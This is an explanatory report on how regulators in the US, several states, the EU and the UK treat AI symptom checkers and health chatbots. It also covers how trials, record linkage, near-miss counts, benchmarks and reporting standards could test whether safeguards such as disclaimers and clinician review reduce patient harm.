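In 2016 Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA set out its current reading of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

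1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

A consumer symptom checker fails the third criterion because its user is not a professional. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take.

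Even so, the FDA does not regulate most symptom checkers in practice. Its 2022 policy lists types of software for which it uses "enforcement discretion", meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules even if they apply. One type uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. Another uses a questionnaire to recommend the right kind of health care facility. The FDA uses this discretion because it considers such software a lower risk to the public.

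That policy appeared two months before ChatGPT and describes checklists and questionnaires. It's unclear whether the policy also covers a chatbot that writes its own answers. In the January guidance, the FDA promised to stay consistent with the policy and to add examples as software for patients evolves.

A developer could instead call its product a wellness tool. Under *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, the FDA does not examine low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. A symptom checker would have trouble qualifying, because such products may not refer to specific diseases or recommend specific clinical action. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could help when a reading is outside the usual range, but only if the message names no disease and doesn't call the reading abnormal.

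These limits are sensible for a sleep tracker, whose maker has no basis for hinting at a diagnosis. For a symptom checker, they would encourage vague advice, because "an evaluation may be helpful" fits within the policy more easily than "this could be a stroke, call an ambulance".

Under the fourth criterion for clinicians' software, clinician review counts as a safeguard, except for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into care pathways can therefore avoid enforcement if a clinician reviews its recommendation, but the same software for acute back pain after an injury can't. A service whose nurses approve a chatbot's triage advice may have trouble using this exemption, since some of its cases will be emergencies.

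The FDA also recommends that such software show the clinician what is unknown about a patient, such as missing data. This could help reviewers catch the omissions they find hardest to spot, if the software detects them.

The FDA's main action on generative AI since January is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that is open for comment until 19 October. It is not guidance and changes no policy. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the FDA would judge risk by how strongly the software directs users towards an action and what happens if they rely on a wrong output. Telling someone with chest pain to stay at home would rank high on both.

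Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA also proposes to assess these products by their competencies, modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. That would suit chatbots better than a test of one narrow function, but the Oxford trial showed that a chatbot that passes an exam may still do badly with real users.

### State laws: a notice or a reviewer

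California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated it. In an online chat, the notice has to stay visible throughout. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

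The law lets a clinic choose between including a notice and having a clinician review the message, although only a review can remove an error. It sets no standard for the review, so the clinic can omit the notice even if the clinician skims the message and misses a stroke. The instructions for reaching a human may be the most useful part of the notice, since the disclaimer in Bickmore's experiment worked mainly by prompting people to contact a professional.

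AB 3030 does not cover someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache at home, because no clinic is involved. AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to AI companies. It bars them from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that imply a licensed human is giving the advice, but it does not regulate the medical advice itself. A chatbot that introduced itself only as "Dr Lee" would probably break the law. The "AI nurse" label in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues is harder to judge, because it mentions AI.

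Several other state laws are also in force:

- In Texas, SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about it. Here the law requires both safeguards.
- Illinois bars AI from providing therapy by itself, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it helps to write.
- Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI can provide mental health care.
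- Utah's HB 452 requires mental health chatbots to state that they are not human, including whenever a user returns after more than a week away.
- California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet social needs, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Most of these laws concern mental health. A symptom checker may fall outside the last four unless it also offers therapy or companionship.

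### European Union: device classes and human oversight

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes from I to III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an outside organisation called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before the device is sold. A missed heart attack can kill, so a strict reading would put many symptom checkers in class III. But the rule only covers software intended for a medical purpose, and the maker of a general chatbot can deny that it has one.

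If a device contains AI and needs a notified body, it also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

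Awareness is a weak remedy, since planted errors misled many of the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 also doesn't require a clinician to check each answer. For a symptom checker used at home, the overseer could be the patient, the person least able to spot a medical error.

The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not bind medical devices yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. Those uses include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so some symptom checkers could face the duty eight months sooner. The duty could also be dropped for medical devices, because in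 December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing them from the products to which Article 14 applies directly.

### United Kingdom: old rules and a proposed replacement

Britain still uses medical device regulations from 2002. The MHRA's *Appendix 1*, a one-page guide to symptom checkers, explains that software may count as a device if it narrows down the conditions that match a user's symptoms or indicates how likely each one is. A tool that simply lists every match, as a reference book might, may therefore not count as a device.

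Much medical software in Britain is in Class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that its product complies with the regulations. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in a higher class, where an outside body checks the evidence. According to the workshop report, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis if the user is a layperson, which would cover many symptom checkers.

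Delegates at the workshop instead felt that "You have this disease" made a product look like a medical device, while "You may have this disease" did not, because it left the decision to the user. These were the delegates' views, not MHRA policy. If regulators adopted this distinction, developers could avoid the rules by adding "may" to every answer, which would make the word meaningless to users.

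Numan, a digital health company, markets its LLM health coach as a wellness tool but plans to have it explain users' blood test results. The coach was one of the workshop's test cases, and delegates thought it might become a medical device once it began interpreting an individual's medical data.

New UK rules may follow from recommendations that a national commission advising the MHRA published on 10 September 2026. The commission wants a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, says in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that patients want to know when AI is used and want it to support clinicians, not replace them. California's AB 3030 doesn't require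 both disclosure and clinician involvement, because providers can omit the AI disclaimer from a message if a licensed clinician has reviewed it.

### Which rules ask for evidence?

| Rule | Safeguard required | Evidence required that it works |
|---|---|---|
| FDA policy on symptom questionnaires | None | None |
| FDA criteria for clinicians' software | A clinician can review the basis for the advice | A description of validation studies (recommended) |
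| California AB 3030 | Notice and contact details, or review | None |
| California AB 489 | No false suggestion of a licensed human | None |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review and notice | None |
| Illinois and Nevada laws on AI therapy | Professional approval (Illinois), no claims to provide care (Nevada) | None |
| Utah HB 452 | Notice | None, but testing can support a legal defence |
| California SB 243 | Procedure for suicidal users | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
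| EU and UK device law | Controls that fit the product's risks | Yes, though the maker may assess it alone in the lowest class |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | The design must allow effective oversight, but no minimum catch rate applies |

Device law is stricter partly because it ranks safeguards. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. A developer that could build a red-flag rule therefore can't rely on a disclaimer alone. ISO 14971, the international risk standard that manufacturers generally follow, also requires them to verify that each control is effective. They can choose the method, however, and a test showing that users notice and understand a warning may be enough, even though it would not show that fewer people delayed care.

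Utah's law encourages companies to file a safety policy with the state but doesn't require it. A company that has filed one can defend itself against some claims if the policy includes testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests should ensure that the chatbot is no riskier for users than a licensed therapist.

California's count of crisis referrals would be a poor measure of whether the safeguard works, because it would leave out the times a referral didn't appear when it should have. A company whose crisis banner appeared as inconsistently as ChatGPT Health's would report only the times it appeared.

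### Should the law demand more?

One argument for stricter rules is that, as the workshop delegates pointed out, a low error rate before release can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. Another is that developers hold the conversation records that would reveal many failures, and outsiders usually can't see them. A law that accepts a safeguard without evidence also gives companies little reason to find out whether it works. Dissatisfaction with the present rules seems common in Britain. A call for evidence by the national commission drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

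The opposing case is largely about access. Trials cost money, and some developers would limit or withdraw their tools. People who live far from a hospital or have symptoms at night would lose the most. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, the FDA has recognised that AI mental health tools could expand care in rural and underserved areas. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, as saying that the January guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

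Developers replace models every few months, so a trial's results may apply to a product that no longer exists. This objection is weaker for trials of disclaimers and review procedures, which could stay the same when the model changes.

The access argument depends heavily on what people use instead, as the invented tool shows. Suppose everyone follows its advice, so 400 of the 2,000 people with an emergency stay at home. Without any tool, 700 would stay at home. A stricter rule would cut the 400 to 200 if everyone kept using the tool, but it drives some users away. If those who leave use nothing instead, the rule reduces delays only if fewer than 40% of users leave, because at 40% the total is again 400 (0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 700). If they switch to a chatbot as good as the original tool, the rule helps as long as anyone keeps using the stricter one.

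Where patients go for advice depends on which products the rule covers. The workshop delegates feared that strict guardrails on regulated tools would send patients to general chatbots that lack them, and recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice altogether. That would close the loophole, but it has a serious drawback, since it would also remove the correct warnings that general chatbots give. A less drastic option is to apply the same rules to any product that regularly tells people where and how soon to seek care, regardless of the purpose stated in its terms of service.

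Regulators in both countries are considering a compromise in which some of the evidence comes after release. The FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The British commission's staged rollout is based on similar reasoning. This would keep tools available while evidence accumulates, but the first users would bear more of the risk. It would also require better data than developers now have, because a company can see that its chatbot told someone to rest at home but doesn't usually learn that the person reached hospital a day late.

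## How could one show that a safeguard reduces harm?

The most direct way is to give a safeguard to half of a tool's users at random and count the injuries in each half. Hardly anyone does this, because serious injuries are rare and difficult to trace to a chatbot. Researchers usually measure something that happens earlier, and some of these measures are much closer to injury than others:

| Outcome, from farthest to nearest | What researchers might count | What it leaves open |
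|---|---|---|
| Text quality | Answers with a disclaimer or a dangerous statement | Whether anyone reads or believes the text |
| Trust | Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 | Whether trust changes a decision |
| Stated intention | People who say "I'd call my doctor" | Whether they would do it |
| Choice in a vignette | Dispositions chosen for an invented patient | Whether people choose the same way when they are ill |
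| Actual care-seeking | Visits in health records | Whether the visit was necessary and soon enough |
| Delay to treatment | Hours from first message to treatment | Whether the delay made the illness worse |
| Injury | Deaths and lasting disability | What caused the difference, unless the safeguard was assigned at random |

The outcomes near the bottom matter more to patients. But many things besides the software affect whether someone dies, so these outcomes are harder to attribute to it, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out.

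Most research on chatbots has measured outcomes far removed from patient injury. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, a review, found six original studies that assessed chatbots. Five used sets of questions or vignettes, and the sixth tested clinicians. An outcome's name can also make it sound closer to injury than it is. The main outcome in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* was "patient-facing safety", but the study rated the text of chatbot answers and enrolled no patients. According to its methods section, the ratings should not be treated as evidence of patient outcomes.

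### What people say and what they do

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared the care people planned to seek with the visits they made. The study followed 1,470 adults in Portugal who used Ada's symptom checker in the app of CUF, a private hospital network. Participants said what care they planned to seek before using the tool and again after reading its report. The researchers then searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed people who had none.

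Of the 659 people whose final plan and later behaviour were both known, only 299 (45%) sought the kind of care they had planned. Another 209 chose something less urgent and 122 something more urgent. Part of the gap may be due to the app, which offered bookable appointments only after people had stated their final plan. Even so, a safeguard's effect on people's stated plans may be very different from its effect on their behaviour.

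### More doctor visits, no fewer injuries

Suppose the invented tool adds "see a doctor if you are worried" to all 88,600 of its reassuring answers, and the share of reassured people who see a doctor within a week rises from 10% to 30%. That is about 17,700 extra visits, so a study of intentions or care-seeking would find a large effect. But the 400 people whose emergency the tool missed need care within hours. If those among them who respond to the new sentence book appointments for days later, the number of injuries stays the same.

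Something similar may have happened in the Kenyan clinics where an AI checked clinicians' notes. All the clinicians with the tool who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. In the later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher with the tool. Yet the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failures, perhaps because many patients would have recovered whatever was in their notes.

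### An experiment with planted errors

A sound experiment would use the same symptom checker for everyone and randomly assign the safeguard. The researchers would also decide in advance which answers are wrong, so that they could count four kinds of advice separately:

| Advice | If the person follows it | If the person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right warning | Gets emergency care | Delays care |
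| False alarm | Makes an unnecessary visit | Stays at home safely |
| Right reassurance | Stays at home safely | Makes an unnecessary visit |
| False reassurance | Delays care | May get care in time |

A single figure for how many people "followed the advice" mixes good and bad results. A disclaimer that made everyone ignore the tool would appear highly effective in a trial in which the tool gave only false reassurance, as in Bickmore's experiment with harmful replies.

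Researchers also have to decide what share of the answers shown to participants should be wrong. A high share makes participants more suspicious than real users would be, but at the invented tool's rate of 0.4%, almost nobody would see a false reassurance. A reasonable compromise is to show each person several cases, with one error at a random position, and to publish the share of errors so that others can recalculate the results for a tool with a different error rate.

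Researchers can plant false advice in vignette studies because the patient is fictional, and they can correct it before participants leave. They can't ethically tell a real person with a stroke to delay treatment. Asking for consent would not solve the problem, since patients would have to know the advice was wrong to agree to the risk, and then they wouldn't follow it.

In a trial with real patients, researchers can randomise the safeguard but must wait for the tool to make mistakes on its own. They also have a duty to step in when they see a mistake. A doctor who reads every chat and phones anyone in danger will prevent many of the injuries that the trial was meant to count.

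### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two percentages, the usual approximation is

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the safeguard. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (its "power"), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none.

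If the safeguard lowers the share of people who follow wrong advice from 40% to 30%, the variances of the two groups add up to 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the squared difference between the shares is 0.01. Each group then needs 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 people. If the safeguard lowers serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the variances add up to only about 0.0015, but the squared difference is 0.00000025, so each group needs about 47,000 people.

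| Outcome | Without safeguard | With safeguard | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | 40% | 30% | 350 |
| Rejecting a right warning | 20% | 22.5% | 4,200 |
| Delaying care because of the invented tool | 240 per 100,000 | 120 per 100,000 | 19,600 |
| Serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |

The second row is easy to overlook. Suppose a safeguard lowers the share of people who follow the hypothetical tool's 400 false reassurances by 10 percentage points, so 40 fewer people delay care. If it also raises the share who reject the tool's 1,600 correct warnings by 2.5 points, 40 more people delay care, and the total number of delays stays the same. A trial with 350 people per group would probably detect the benefit but not the harm.

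Even the trial with 94,000 people would depend on about 70 injuries, 47 in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. Misclassifying a dozen of them could change the conclusion. Agweyu and colleagues also had few deaths and hospital admissions to compare, 14 among patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 17 among the others. Those counts are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these outcomes to almost a doubling. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The paper calls the tool "safe" in its abstract but cautions in its discussion that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

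For a company like OpenAI, the obstacle would be finding out what happened to participants, not recruiting them. ChatGPT gets health questions from 40 million people a day, which is more than 94,000 every four minutes.

### Staggered introduction

Health services can make a large trial cheaper by introducing a safeguard at some clinics earlier than at others, in random order, and using their routine records. The clinics that are still waiting show what would have happened anyway, for example during a flu season. This doesn't reduce the number of patients needed, and usually increases it, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The increase is a factor of

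1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × correlation between patients at the same clinic

With 1,000 patients per clinic, a correlation of just 0.001 between patients in the same clinic doubles the size of the trial of serious harm, from 94,000 people to 188,000.

English general practices have tried this design with an AI triage tool. The ISRCTN registry entry *AI triage in general practice* (2024) describes a plan for 40 practices that use an online form called Patchs. Half were to get an AI add-on at once, and the rest after a year. The add-on flags urgent requests to staff and tells patients what to do next, such as going to the emergency department. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late, since such delays can lead directly to injury. The planned completion date was 30 April 2026, and the entry lists no results.

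The trial has two weaknesses as a test of safety. Practices in the waiting group could ask for the add-on during the study, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Practice staff also decide which requests count as urgent, so the results would miss any emergency that both the AI and the staff overlook. Because the trial compares practices with and without the AI, it can't isolate the effect of any safeguard within the AI.

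### Linking chats to hospital records

Record linkage connects a person's chat with their later visits, admissions and diagnoses. It can identify people who were told to wait and then reached hospital with a heart attack and, if the records are complete, show how often this happens. Showing that the advice caused the delay also requires a comparison group, because some people fall seriously ill after correct reassurance and others would have waited anyway.

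The Portuguese study shows how limited the available records can be. The app invited 33,746 users, and Cotte and colleagues learned what 721 of them did next. Admissions to CUF's own hospitals require a large deposit, so many patients who need a bed go to public hospitals, whose records the researchers could not see. The study could therefore be missing the people who were most seriously harmed.

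The study also had no control group. Five of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned later needed emergency care, compared with 13 of the 132 who had gone straight to the emergency department and had to return. This looks reassuring, but people who go straight to an emergency department are probably sicker to begin with. (The paper's discussion also mentions a reduction in emergency visits. Its own figures show an increase, from 96 people who planned one to 152 who made one.)

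A chatbot company would find it harder than a hospital network does to link users to their medical records, because it would need their consent and enough identifying information to match them to records that often come from several providers.

Manchester researchers began another study of Patchs in April 2025. One aim, according to the University of Manchester's *AI Triage Accuracy Protocol* (2025), is to test whether the AI's performance holds up over time. According to copies of the study's registration on Syfrah (2025) and Tundra Space (2025), it is to run until July 2029 and include 226,821 patients, more than twice the 94,000 people in the calculation for serious harm. But its main outcome is a measure of accuracy, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are urgent with the share of urgent cases that the AI flags.

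### Near misses and incident reports

A trial could test a safeguard by counting near misses, which are errors that could have injured someone but didn't. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines. Harmful recommendations still appeared in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no injuries, so near misses occurred in about 4.6% of visits. A trial with about 980 patients per group could detect a safeguard that halved that rate.

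That is far fewer than 47,000, but the smaller number is enough only if injuries fall in proportion to near misses. A reviewer who catches wrong doses but overlooks missed diagnoses could halve the near misses and leave the worst injuries as common as before. Auditors should at least count near misses by severity. They should also read the chats that ended in reassurance, because nobody else is likely to read them.

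Incident reporting relies on patients or clinicians to notice a problem and report it. Like published case reports, it can reveal an unexpected kind of failure, but not how common it is.

Korom and colleagues found no patient safety reports in which the AI tool's advice had actively caused harm. Even if staff reported every injury, finding none in roughly 20,000 visits with the tool would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 6,700 visits. A safeguard that makes people more alert to errors may also increase reports even as injuries fall.

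Another British project, under way in 2026, won't measure injuries either. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a nine-month evaluation of AI triage in the NHS, due to finish in January 2027. The researchers plan to use interviews, workshops and observation of staff at work. These methods can show why a receptionist ignores an alert or a patient abandons a form, which a trial often can't, but they can't show how many people are harmed as a result.

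### What benchmarks can test

Developers often cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with automatic scoring. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and scoring criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The survey reports that the best models doubled their average scores within a year, but that performance fell by a third in the worst case and stayed unreliable in emergencies.

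A developer can test whether a guardrail changes the answers by running the same benchmark cases with and without it. But a benchmark can't show whether a disclaimer changes what users do or whether a tired nurse spots an error, because it involves no real users or nurses. Some benchmarks add a simulated patient, but *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which uses one, acknowledges that a language model can't reproduce real patients' uncertainty. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) warns that public test cases may have been in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's score.

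Average scores can barely register improvements in rare but dangerous cases. Suppose a benchmark scores each of 5,000 conversations from 0 to 1, and a guardrail corrects completely wrong advice in 20 of them. Those corrections could be the most valuable change the developer makes, but they raise the average by only 0.4 percentage points. Differences in answer length could easily hide a change that small. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) notes that HealthBench's unadjusted scores tend to favour longer answers, and that adjusting for length changed the models' ranking on the benchmark's hardest cases. Since longer explanations can also make readers overconfident, a developer who optimises for the score might make over-reliance worse.

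Automatic grading can also exaggerate an improvement. In the first Penda study, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 did the grading and 13% when physicians did.

### Reporting standards

Other researchers can judge a result only if the paper reports what was tested. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 early studies of health chatbots. Most gave too little information to identify the model, and fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the questions. The resulting checklist, CHART, has 12 items divided into 39 parts, including the model's version, the exact prompts, the date and place of each query, and any harmful answers.

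CHART covers studies in which researchers ask a chatbot questions and grade its replies, so it applies mainly to the first row of the table of outcomes. It does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, and Huo and colleagues advise using the standard checklists for those designs alongside it. A study can report everything CHART asks for and provide no evidence about harm.

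DECIDE-AI is more useful for a safeguard that is about to be used with patients for the first time. It applies to early clinical tests of AI decision support and covers safety, usefulness, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, suggests that even a study's abstract should list the key safety endpoints. The cases in which the AI was wrong matter most in a safeguard trial. Under CONSORT-AI, a standard for full trials, researchers should analyse these cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

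### When the model changes first

The randomised trial in Kenya tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. It enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared on 26 June 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several later models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for that moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

A better model can make an old result too pessimistic, and it can also make a useful safeguard harmful. The safeguard described above prevented 40 delays and caused 40. If an update cuts the hypothetical tool's false reassurances from 400 to 100, its correct warnings rise to 1,900. If the safeguard affects users in the same way as before, it then prevents 10 delays and causes about 48.

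Researchers can keep a trial useful after the model is updated by reporting separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. A developer can then combine those responses with the new model's error rates to estimate the safeguard's effect. This works only if people respond to the new model's advice as they did to the old one's, and more fluent or more accurate answers may change how much they trust it. A developer could instead keep assigning the safeguard at random through each update and compare users of the same version. This would keep the trial current, but each version might be replaced before it had enough users with known outcomes.
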